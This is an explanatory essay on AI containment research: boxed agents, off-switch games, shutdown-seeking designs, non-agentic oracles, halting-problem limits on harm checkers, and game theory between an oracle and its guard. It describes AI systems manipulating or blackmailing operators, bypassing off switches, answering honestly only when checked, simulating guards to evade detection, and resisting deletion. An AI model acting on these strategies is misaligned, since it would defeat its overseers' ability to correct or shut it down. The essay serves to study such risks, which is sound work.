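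### Locking the operator in with the machine

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), that runs on a computer in a sealed room with its operator. The operator reads its messages and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent chooses its actions to maximise its reward for the present episode alone. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the computer records a reward of zero for every step left in the episode, and then the door opens.

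In an episode of 100 steps, an agent that persuades the operator to leave after step 40 can score at most 40, but it could score up to 100 if the operator stays. Anything the operator does for it outside comes too late to raise its score. The agent may still try to manipulate the operator, but its aim would be to get a high score while the operator is in the room.

This reasoning works only if the agent understands its situation, which it has to learn from experience. Its experience fits two theories equally well. In one, its reward is the number the operator enters. In the other, its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter after the door opens. An agent that believed the second theory would have a reason to influence the outside world.

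To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a theory that needs twenty extra cells starts with a weight 10^20 times smaller. A theory that tracks the outside world as well as the room should need extra cells, so the agent should eventually reject it.

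Their theorem is that, as β approaches zero, so does the probability that the agent fails to settle eventually on theories in which outside events caused by its actions don't affect its reward. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The true theory of the world is among those the agent considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate theory that would give the agent outside ambitions needs more memory than the true one.
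- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The first assumption makes the agent impossible to build as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world under a vast number of theories. Cohen and colleagues support the second with an intuition and some modest evidence. AI agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, but this is far from showing how a superintelligence would represent the world outside a locked room.

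The theorem also describes only what happens eventually. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, long before it knew enough to make plans involving the outside world. This seems plausible, since a human mentor chooses the agent's actions in some episodes and could demonstrate the rule early on.

Even if all of this works, the operator can reward only what a person can judge inside the room. Nobody can test forty compounds there, so the agent is rewarded for making a convincing case, whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest using another episode to ask for the best argument against a proposal. They don't regard this kind of deception as dangerous, because people can correct it and try again. That seems too relaxed, since a convincing mistake about a drug could kill patients even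 if the agent had no ambitions outside the room.

They are more worried about blackmail. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it high marks, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to cancel the threat after getting them. Their answer is that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This works against an open threat, but an operator who didn't know which of his actions would carry it out might have to do nothing for a long time.

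### Making the off switch a source of information

An AI that cares about the future might still leave its off switch alone if it could learn something from the person who controls the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI that wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The AI can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

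Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A perfectly rational human would allow the action only when it was good, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The AI prefers to keep its off switch because the human will use it only when that is best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, when the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad.

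People make mistakes, however. If the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

This falls to 2 at e = 0.4, and beyond that point the AI does better by ignoring the human. If the AI were 90 percent sure that its action was good, acting would be worth 8 and waiting 9 − 10e, so waiting would stop being the better choice at e = 0.1. At 99 percent, the limit would be e = 0.01. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the AI defers only while the overseer is wrong less often than the AI would be. A superintelligence would probably be wrong less often than its overseers, in which case it would not defer to them.

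Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have a more general formula for an AI whose uncertainty about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

E[π′] measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the AI's best guess. As the AI becomes more certain, σ² shrinks and the AI has less reason to wait. People would sometimes want this. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

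Designers could keep the AI deferential by making it less certain than its evidence justifies, but it would then be less useful. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the AI produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that insisting on deference reduced that value more when the AI had more actions to choose from. In their model, the off switch is also the AI's only source of information about what the human wants. They note that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

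Later work keeps the basic result but changes the assumptions about people. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg and colleagues (2017) allow any pattern of belief and irrationality and show that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that if the human's reasoning is limited, the AI will remain under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the human wants, rather than giving a single best guess as standard neural networks do.

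A different problem arises when the AI and the human know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with a program for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the program works on. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

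| Value of running the program | Program suits old version | Program suits new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse on the old version, where running the program is worth −1 on average, and agree on the new one, where it is worth +2. The average over all four cases is then 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 7/4, if the assistant runs old-version programs without asking and asks only about new-version programs. So the best policy sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though the human is perfectly rational and both sides want the same thing.

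Garber and colleagues also prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. A superintelligent oracle would probably be closer to the second case. Telling the human more isn't a reliable fix, since they find cases where this makes the AI defer less. An oracle that shared its operators' goals might therefore still bypass them, and the operators could easily mistake this for hostility.

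### Giving the AI a reason to want shutdown

Building an AI that neither resists nor seeks shutdown is difficult. Thornley proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so, and that more patient agents will give up more. An agent that prefers to stay on will try to keep the button from being pressed, and one that prefers to be off will try to get somebody to press it. An agent could be exactly indifferent between the two, but a slight improvement in either prospect would give it a preference.

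Benavoli and colleagues propose to give shutdown instructions absolute priority. An AI that only lost 1,000 points for disobeying would still disobey for a task worth 1,001. Under their "lexicographic" scheme, the AI instead compares its options first by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. This determines what the AI should do after it receives a shutdown instruction, but an AI that would obey every such instruction may still prefer not to receive one.

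*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes making shutdown the AI's only final goal. The operators put barriers between the AI and its off switch, then offer to remove them in exchange for useful work. They also design the barriers so that a dangerous ability would get the AI past them. For example, the switch might be in a safe that only an expert code-breaker could open. An AI that became able to break codes would use that ability to switch itself off, which would alert the operators.

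One advantage of this goal over most others is that an AI can't do anything further once it has shut itself down. An AI that wants to make a thousand paperclips, by contrast, may keep checking and adding to the pile because it can never be quite certain that it has succeeded. Shutdown is also easier to define than human flourishing. It could be defined, for example, as computing activity below some threshold. Training could still go wrong, though. Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI might come to value pressing the button for its own sake, and then disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it.

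Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, adds a second goal and a second box. The AI's primary goal is to shut down, and its secondary goal is to be helpful. It sits in a deliberately weak inner box, inside an outer box that is as strong as its builders can make it, with the off switch between them. An AI that can get out of the inner box should switch itself off before it tries the outer one. Conitzer sketches a proof that people using this setup would never create a dangerous AI, given four assumptions:

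- For every dangerous set of abilities, some weaker set is enough to get out of the inner box.
- People test an AI with abilities between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That AI immediately leaves the inner box and presses the switch.
- People then stop building stronger AIs.

Conitzer regards these as strong assumptions. The last may be the hardest to satisfy, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to strengthen the inner box and try again. People might also come to depend on an AI that later reaches the switch and turns itself off.

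The best-known objection is that a shutdown-seeking AI would misbehave so that people would switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson answer that such failures are relatively safe and that designers could learn from them. Designers could also make misbehaviour less rewarding with a "slow shutdown", which first leaves the AI with too little computing power to cause trouble. But Goldstein and Robinson concede that designing a suitable environment for a superintelligence may be impossible. An oracle that could threaten something terrible might well get a quick shutdown, and conflict would then arise from its operators refusing to switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson also say that a shutdown-seeking AI might resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal.

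### Building an oracle with no goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that is meant to have no preferences, including about being shut down. One component, the world model, generates theories that explain the available data and gives more weight to simpler ones. The other, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true. It keeps no memory between questions.

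The Scientist AI proposal describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals, and the means to affect the world. It argues that a system needs all three to cause the loss of control it warns about, so removing one should prevent most of the danger. The Scientist AI has no goals by design, and its only action is to report probabilities. For a given world model, each question has exactly one correct probability, so a perfectly trained inference machine could not choose an answer for its effect on readers. Operators can rule out self-fulfilling forecasts by asking about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence.

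Real training only approximates this ideal, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They expect more computing power to bring the system closer to it, making the system both more accurate and safer. That would be the opposite of the usual worry, that AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, but it depends on the remaining errors being harmless. A small but systematic bias toward answers that influence people could be more dangerous than a large random error.

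People could also turn an unmodified Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent pursuing some goal would do next, carrying out each answer, and reporting the results. To guard against this, the proposal would have another copy of the Scientist AI estimate the risk of each question and answer, and the system would withhold any answer whose estimated risk is too high. The same method could screen the actions of ordinary AI agents, provided the Scientist AI is at least as capable as the agent it checks.

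*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) criticises this use of the design, arguing from its theorems that a Scientist AI can't reliably block every harmful prompt sent to a more powerful agent. The paper also questions why anyone would still use the untrusted agent if the guard were equally capable. People may want an agent even when they have a trustworthy adviser, because agents can carry out long tasks in the world. The criticism is mostly about guarding other systems, and it doesn't show that a Scientist AI answering questions would want to escape.

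Work on the idea has continued at LawZero, a Montreal organisation that Bengio launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July 2026, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported on LawZero's formal safety case, a structured argument for the safety of a non-agentic AI that would monitor, assess and block other models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) still described the system as under construction that November. For a superintelligent version, any such argument would have to account for the differences between the ideal predictor and the neural network that training actually produces.

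### If the oracle expects its operators to delete it

For designs that reward the oracle one episode at a time, the timing of an expected deletion matters more than whether the oracle expects one. A BoMAI agent that expects its operators to delete it after the door opens would lose no reward, because its rewards for the episode are already complete. If it expects the operator to cut the power after step 40 of 100, it could lose up to 60 points if each step is worth up to one point, so it has a reason to flatter or threaten the operator. But it still has no reason to leave the room, since leaving would also end its rewards.

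The counterfactual oracle shuts down before anyone reads its answer, so deleting it at that point changes nothing. But when no one reads an answer, the oracle has to wait for its score. If it expects to be deleted before the score arrives, it has less reason to be accurate and more reason to use any flaw in its containment to prevent the deletion.

Conitzer doubts that even reading the answers only after shutdown is entirely safe. An AI might write something designed to trick people into restarting it outside its box, because it thinks they may be looking before the shutdown. The counterfactual oracle would lose very little by trying this. If a correct answer earns 1 point and people score only 1 percent of answers, an honest answer is worth 0.01 points on average. Suppose training had left the oracle with some concern for later rewards, and it valued freedom at 99 points, like the patient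 agent in Saklakov's model. It would then gain by writing a manipulative answer if it thought the answer had more than about a one in ten thousand chance of working.

The result of the off-switch game depends on the human having a good reason to use the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast an informed human decision with a lightning strike, which tells the AI nothing about whether its action was good. A scheduled deletion tells it nothing about that either. In the example where acting is worth 2 and waiting for a perfect overseer is worth 6, let d be the probability that deletion comes before the overseer can approve anything. Waiting is then worth 6 × (1 − d), which is less than the value of acting when d exceeds two thirds. For an AI that is 90 percent sure of its action, the limit is only about 11 percent. So an AI that would defer to a careful overseer might not defer to one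 who deletes systems on a schedule.

A shutdown-seeking AI would welcome permanent deletion. But if it expected to be deleted whatever it did, its operators could no longer use shutdown to reward useful work. A Scientist AI that worked as designed would estimate the probability of its own deletion like any other probability, without preferring either outcome. The prospect of deletion might make a low-bandwidth oracle want to escape more, but the oracle could still only choose answers from its list.

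All the reward-based designs also assume that training produces an AI that wants exactly what the reward measures. An agent trained like BoMAI might come to value approval in general instead of its reward for the current episode, and its operators might not notice while it was behaving well. It would then lose all the approval it hoped to earn later if it were deleted, so even a small chance of escape could be worth taking.

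## Whether an escape attempt can be predicted

Operators who can't be sure that training has removed the oracle's motive to escape would want to know whether it will try. The argument's fifth premise is that they, or a containment AI working for them, could foresee that the oracle would use a flaw. They might infer this from the oracle's incentives, its program, or its past answers. Certainty is possible only for programs designed to be checkable, and none of these methods is good at predicting when an attempt would happen.

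### What an oracle's incentives reveal

Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. People could go by the goal its designers tried to give it, if they succeeded, by human motives it might have inherited, if it was copied from a human brain, or by the instrumental goals that almost any agent in its position would have. Only the last approach helps much when an oracle's final goals are in doubt. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to pursue things like its own survival, but he doesn't expect people to foresee how, since it could devise plans that would never occur to them.

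In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's actions, even knowing its goals. If a person could predict its decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be equally intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. At most, this rules out a person predicting every decision unaided. A technician who is less intelligent than the oracle can still predict that it will add two numbers correctly, and a guard could predict much of its behavior by running a copy and watching what it does.

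The proof also matters less to a guard who only wants to cut the power, because that guard needs to know whether the oracle will try to escape, not how. Similarly, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue knew it would try to win without knowing its next move. The method matters more to a guard who wants to repair the flaw and keep the oracle running.

Even the general tendency is disputed. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligence with randomly selected desires and works out which choices those desires would make rational. He concludes that we shouldn't think it more likely than not to make choices that promote its survival. He does find biases towards choices that leave less to chance and choices that keep more options open later. For a boxed oracle, these biases could favour opposite choices, because an escape attempt leaves much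 to chance but would open up many options if it worked. But training doesn't select desires at random, a concern that Gallow grants is fair but sets aside.

Operators could do better if they knew the particular oracle well. In Saklakov's model they would need its discount factor γ, its own estimate *p* of the risk of shutdown, and the cost of escaping. Small errors in these numbers make a large difference. With *p* at 0.01, and an escape that always succeeds, the model gives these results:

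| Discount factor (γ) | Escape is worthwhile if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 48.75 |
| 0.98 | 15.4 |
| 0.95 | 2.2 |
| 0.90 | never worthwhile, even if free |

If operators put the discount factor γ at 0.98 when it was really 0.99, the oracle would give up three times as much to get out as they predicted. Saklakov calls his 5 percent threshold for a significant incentive somewhat arbitrary, but he set it to leave room for errors of about 1 percent in estimating the AI's payoffs. Expecting errors that small seems optimistic, because nobody has a reliable way to measure a trained neural network's discount factor, if it has one at all.

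Even a guard who knew the numbers exactly might not be able to predict what the oracle would do. Saklakov cites a result that planning is PSPACE-complete when an agent sees only part of its situation, so every known general method can take exponentially long. The guard also couldn't use the numbers to predict when an attempt would happen, because that depends on when the oracle finds a good enough flaw, and a guard who knew about the flaw would already have closed it.

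### Why no procedure can check every program

Unlike somebody trying to predict a person, a guard can read the oracle's program. In their 2021 journal article *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argue that reading the program isn't enough for total containment. They base their argument on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually finish or run forever.

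Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. If such a procedure existed, somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, running forever if the prediction is that it will finish and finishing if the prediction is that it will run forever. So the procedure would be wrong about that program.

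The proof about harm turns a perfect harm-checker into a solution to the halting problem:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running that program on that input would harm people.
2. Pick any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't harm anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something that harms people.
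4. HaltHarm is harmful if T finishes and harmless if T runs forever.
5. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. "Yes" means that T finishes, and "no" means that it runs forever.
6. This would work for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm can't exist.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program, a few lines long, that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproven, is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10^18, so the program will keep the safe closed for a very long time, but certifying that it will never open the safe requires proving the conjecture.

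Alfonseca and colleagues connect the harm problem to containment by defining containment as stopping a program when there is reason to predict that it would harm people, and letting it run otherwise. They also assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, so predicting its behavior would involve solving every case of the harm problem.

### Checking particular programs and refusing the rest

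*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that the theorem is about a single procedure for all programs, while engineers only need to understand the particular program in front of them. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) also notes that the result applies only to arbitrary programs.

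The assumption that a superintelligence can run any program is meant to rule out this reply. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs as part of its work. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, but that doesn't make people unpredictable in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues expect that restrictions tight enough to allow formal proof would make a superintelligence useless against epidemics, poverty or climate change.

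Their objection is stronger for an AI that acts freely in the world than for an oracle. The operators can limit how long the oracle works on a question and hold its answer back until it has finished, so they don't need to know in advance whether the computation will end. They do need to know whether reading the answer will lead somebody to do something harmful, and they couldn't learn that from a solution to the halting problem unless they could first define harm precisely. The proof treats harm as a single explicit operation, but a manipulative answer contains no such operation for a checker to find. So the theorem seems to misidentify what makes harm from an oracle hard to predict. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and counts this as a great potential source of risk.

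A guard could also refuse any program it can't verify. A guard that refuses everything never lets a harmful program run, so the theorem rules out only a guard that blocks every harmful program and also allows every harmless one. Pérez-Acle works out that a guard needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse. The list may include or omit any other program. Some operating systems already have a checker of this kind, eBPF, which admits only extensions to the system's core that it can prove safe.

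Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the same idea to AI. They would build systems from components with proven properties and force them to stop after a fixed number of steps. A "judge" program would then check each output and replace any it rejected with a harmless default. This guarantees that the output satisfies the judge, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. For an oracle, the judge would have to detect answers written to manipulate the reader.

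Refusing whatever is unverified can also reject a lot of harmless work. Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule on tiny simulated machines, admitting only those containing no forbidden operation. It admitted 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3 percent of those with five. A more sophisticated rule would admit more, but an oracle is far more complicated than a five-state machine.

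Ordinary programs are fairly easy to judge as safe or unsafe. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that about 1.6 percent were unsafe. Watching a program for eight steps missed 30 percent of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but watching for 128 steps missed none that he could classify. Hard cases are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose, which an oracle that wanted to escape would have a reason to do if its operators asked it for software.

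### An oracle that can simulate its guard

Turing's trick of doing the opposite of what is predicted also works against a guard that has to decide within a time limit. Pérez-Acle describes a program that runs a copy of the guard to learn the guard's verdict on the program itself. The program opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden", so any guard that decides with time to spare is wrong about it.

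One simulation tested eight guards against programs written to defeat them, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The guard that ran the program for the whole time limit was right every time, while the other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit. If this result carries over to an oracle, a guard can't rely on a shortcut and may have to run the oracle in isolation to see what it does.

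An oracle that wanted to escape would act much like this program, even if it had no desire to prove its guard wrong. It would try to escape when it expected the guard to predict no attempt, and behave if it expected to be stopped. A guard that predicted an attempt would then see none, and couldn't tell whether it had prevented one or raised a false alarm.

The oracle needs the guard's code, or a good model of it, to use the trick, and enough computing power to run it in time. Operators could keep the code secret and give the guard the larger computer. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker must use roughly as much memory as the programs it checks, or more, to always be right about programs of that size. A containment AI might therefore have to be at least as large as the oracle, and Melo and colleagues point out that checking the containment AI would take an even larger computer. Secrecy also weakens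 over time unless the operators reset the oracle, because the oracle can learn something about the guard from each of the guard's reactions.

A guard could also stop the oracle from making it wrong every time by tossing a coin that the oracle couldn't see and predicting an attempt on heads. It would then be right half the time whatever the oracle did, but that isn't accurate enough to be much use. Pérez-Acle proves that randomness can't solve the general problem. If a randomised guard had at least a two-thirds chance of being right about every program, somebody could calculate its more likely verdict in each case and so build a guard that was always right, which is impossible. One of the seven losing guards in his simulation tossed a coin. It presumably lost every time because the computer generated the tosses from a fixed starting number, so the program could reproduce them.

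### What a clean record proves

Randomness is more useful for deciding which answers to check, as Armstrong proposed in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. If a fraction *r* of all the oracle's answers are bad, the chance that a thousand random checks find nothing is

(1 − r)^1000.

This falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 0.003, hence the limit of 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence.

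If the operators check 1,000 answers and find no bad ones, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 30 answers in 10,000 are bad. But a single bad answer might be enough for an escape. If exactly one answer in 10,000 were an attempt, checking 1,000 of them would miss it nine times out of ten. To lower the limit to one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the operators would need to check about 30,000 answers without finding a bad one.

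None of this holds if the oracle can tell which answers people will check. It could then answer those honestly, keep a perfect record, and use the rest however it liked. Even if people choose which answers to check only after the oracle has given them, it may recognise a question whose answer nobody can check. Armstrong warns against special test questions for the same reason.

He is also doubtful about "honey-pots", tempting resources placed where the oracle is forbidden to go. They could catch an AI early in its development, but he expects them to be nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise an obvious trap. He has more hope for putting the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate, because a lie would work only if they all told the same one. This could expose false answers, but perhaps not true ones that each oracle had chosen for their effect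 on the reader.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that if an AI can recognise when people are evaluating it, no finite set of behavioural tests can separate two explanations that predict the same behaviour during the tests. An oracle with a clean record might always be honest, or it might be honest only until it finds a flaw in its box that it can exploit nine times in ten. Both explanations predict the same behaviour until it finds such a flaw, even if the oracle never knows when people are testing it. A guard who could read the oracle's reasoning might tell them apart sooner, provided that this reasoning really produced the oracle's answers.

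### When most alarms are false

The guard could also watch every session for signs of an attempt. Suppose that one session in 10,000 contains one, and that the guard's detector catches 99 percent of attempts and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless sessions. A million sessions would then produce these results:

| | Sessions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With an attempt | 100 | 99 |
| Without an attempt | 999,900 | 9,999 |
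| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, so about 99% are false. The detector is accurate, but harmless sessions are so much more common than escape attempts that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

If the guard shuts the oracle down at every alarm, the risk of shutdown is about 1 percent per session, nearly all of it from false alarms. An oracle that had never tried to escape would face the same risk. The detector alone would create this threat, and in Saklakov's model, a patient agent facing a 1 percent threat of shutdown needs only slightly better than even odds of success to try escaping.

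The same detector also makes those odds hard to get. If it stops 99 attempts in 100, the oracle has about a 1 percent chance of success and does better to stay. But people could only measure that rate on attempts they knew about, many of which they would probably have staged. A superintelligent oracle would choose a method it expected the detector to miss. The detector would therefore deter only oracles that couldn't find such a method, though its false alarms would threaten every oracle.

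Operators could reduce the threat by running a second detector on the flagged sessions. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain, and the risk of shutdown would fall to about 0.02 percent per session. However, operators would miss about two attempts in 100 instead of one. The mistakes also probably wouldn't be fully independent, since the second detector would often flag the same harmless conversations as the first.

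The operators could also respond to an alarm by withholding the answer and leaving the oracle running while a person reads the session. They would lose about 1 percent of their answers, and this response would threaten a harmless oracle much less. But people would have to read about 10,000 sessions to find the 99 real attempts, and in those sessions the oracle may have written its answer to persuade whoever read it.

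## What happens when each side expects the other to strike first

A guard that can't tell a real escape attempt from a false alarm must still decide how to respond, and the oracle has to guess that decision. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how guesses like these can cause violence that nobody wants. In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. The burglar may want only to leave, and the householder may be glad to let him. But if the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, he has a reason to shoot first, and the burglar, who can work this out, then has a reason to shoot first too. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

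The security dilemma is a slower version of the same problem, in which the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe. A guard might install a faster power switch only as a precaution, but the switch puts an oracle that values staying on in more danger. The oracle might study the weak points of its room only in case it needs them, but to the guard this looks exactly like planning an escape.

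*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) distinguishes pre-emptive wars, which forestall an attack that seems imminent, from preventive wars, which stop a rival from growing stronger. Pre-emption makes sense only if moving first is an advantage. In the sealed room it is an advantage for both sides, because the oracle can't escape once the power is off, and cutting the power won't stop an oracle that has already copied itself elsewhere.

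### Two games that are easy to confuse

Whether fear alone can start a conflict depends on what each side would do if it felt safe. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by striking, whatever the other does. The table lists the oracle's payoff first and the guard's second.

| | Guard strikes | Guard holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle strikes | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Oracle holds back | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

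The oracle does better by striking whatever the guard does, getting 1 instead of 0 if the guard strikes and 5 instead of 3 if the guard holds back. The guard faces the same payoffs, so both strike and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Reassurance doesn't help, because each side would attack even an opponent it knew would hold back.

In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, peace is worth more than a successful surprise attack:

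| | Guard strikes | Guard holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle strikes | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Oracle holds back | 0, 3 | 4, 4 |

Now each side wants to do whatever the other does. If both expect peace, neither gains by striking, and if both expect an attack, neither gains by holding back, so both outcomes are equilibria. With these numbers, the oracle should hold back as long as it thinks the guard is less than 50 percent likely to strike. If that chance is 40 percent, for example, holding back is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and striking is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2.

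### How a few aggressors can alarm everyone

In practice, neither side knows the other's payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström analyse a game in which each player knows how costly an attack would be for itself but not for its opponent. A few players are true aggressors, who would attack anyone. The rest, the "security-seekers", prefer peace but would attack if they expected to be attacked. Under certain conditions everybody attacks, even if the chance of meeting a true aggressor is close to zero.

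In one numerical example that meets those conditions, 5 percent of players are true aggressors. The security-seekers who mind war least attack because they fear the aggressors, which raises the share of attackers to 10 percent. The next most willing players then become afraid and attack too, so the share rises to 14 percent, then 19, and eventually 100.

The chain reaction can stop if enough players would hold back even when sure the other side would attack. An oracle that didn't care about being shut down would be one such player. Designs that remove the motive to escape could therefore also reassure the guard, provided the guard could tell they had worked.

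A side can also show it is peaceful by giving up the ability to attack. In another version of the game, players first decide whether to mobilise, and only those who do can attack. If true aggressors are rare enough, the players who most dislike war don't mobilise, and peace becomes possible. A guard could similarly remove the explosives from the room, or hand the power switch to a committee that takes a day to decide. But the oracle learns about the room only through the cable, so it might not believe the guard had done either.

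Friendly messages can help too when aggressors are rare. But in the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström describe, aggressors also send friendly messages, so a guard couldn't conclude from an oracle's friendly messages that it was safe. Motives can be hard to read even decades later. People often say the First World War began because each power feared the others would strike first, but the historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany wanted to expand.

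### Why a right not to be switched off may not bring peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026, Virginia Law Review) argues that current law would put people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Its payoffs are those in the first table multiplied by a thousand. The paper is about AIs of roughly human ability, with a wide margin on either side, whose goals partly conflict with people's.

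The law treats the AI as its owner's property. If the AI's goals overlap with the owner's by 40 percent, the owner would do better with a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent, and so has a reason to delete even a peaceful AI. The AI has a reason to disable people before they can delete it, and would also gain the resources they use. Each side has a reason to disable the other permanently, because an opponent that recovers could retaliate. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't deter it, since it already expects to be deleted.

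Salib and Goldstein present these payoffs as reasonable assumptions, not measurements. They acknowledge that the situation could instead be an assurance game, and say they use the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest problem to solve. That makes the model useful for testing a remedy, but only weak evidence that AIs and people would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

A natural remedy is a legal right not to be switched off. In the model, without this right, people who attack an AI that doesn't fight back get 5,000, and the AI gets 0. With the right, people can still make the AI work for them but must treat it better, so they might get 3,500 and the AI 1,500. The AI then gets more by obeying (1,500) than by fighting (1,000), and people get more than they would by leaving the AI alone (3,000).

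But this result depends on the numbers. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI still needs more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves people with less than 2,999, so they would do better by leaving it alone. The AI would then attack them, because that would bring it 3,999 instead of 3,000. The original problem is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no right of this kind solves it.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that the AI would believe the promise. People have to give something up to honour the right, and the more generous the right is, the more they would gain by withdrawing it. An oracle would have the same doubt about a guard that promised never to cut the power but could still do so.

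### Could trade keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as an AI developing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them bring each side 5,001. That is slightly more than a surprise attack would bring, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

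Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in this research, neither trading partner had the power to delete the other.

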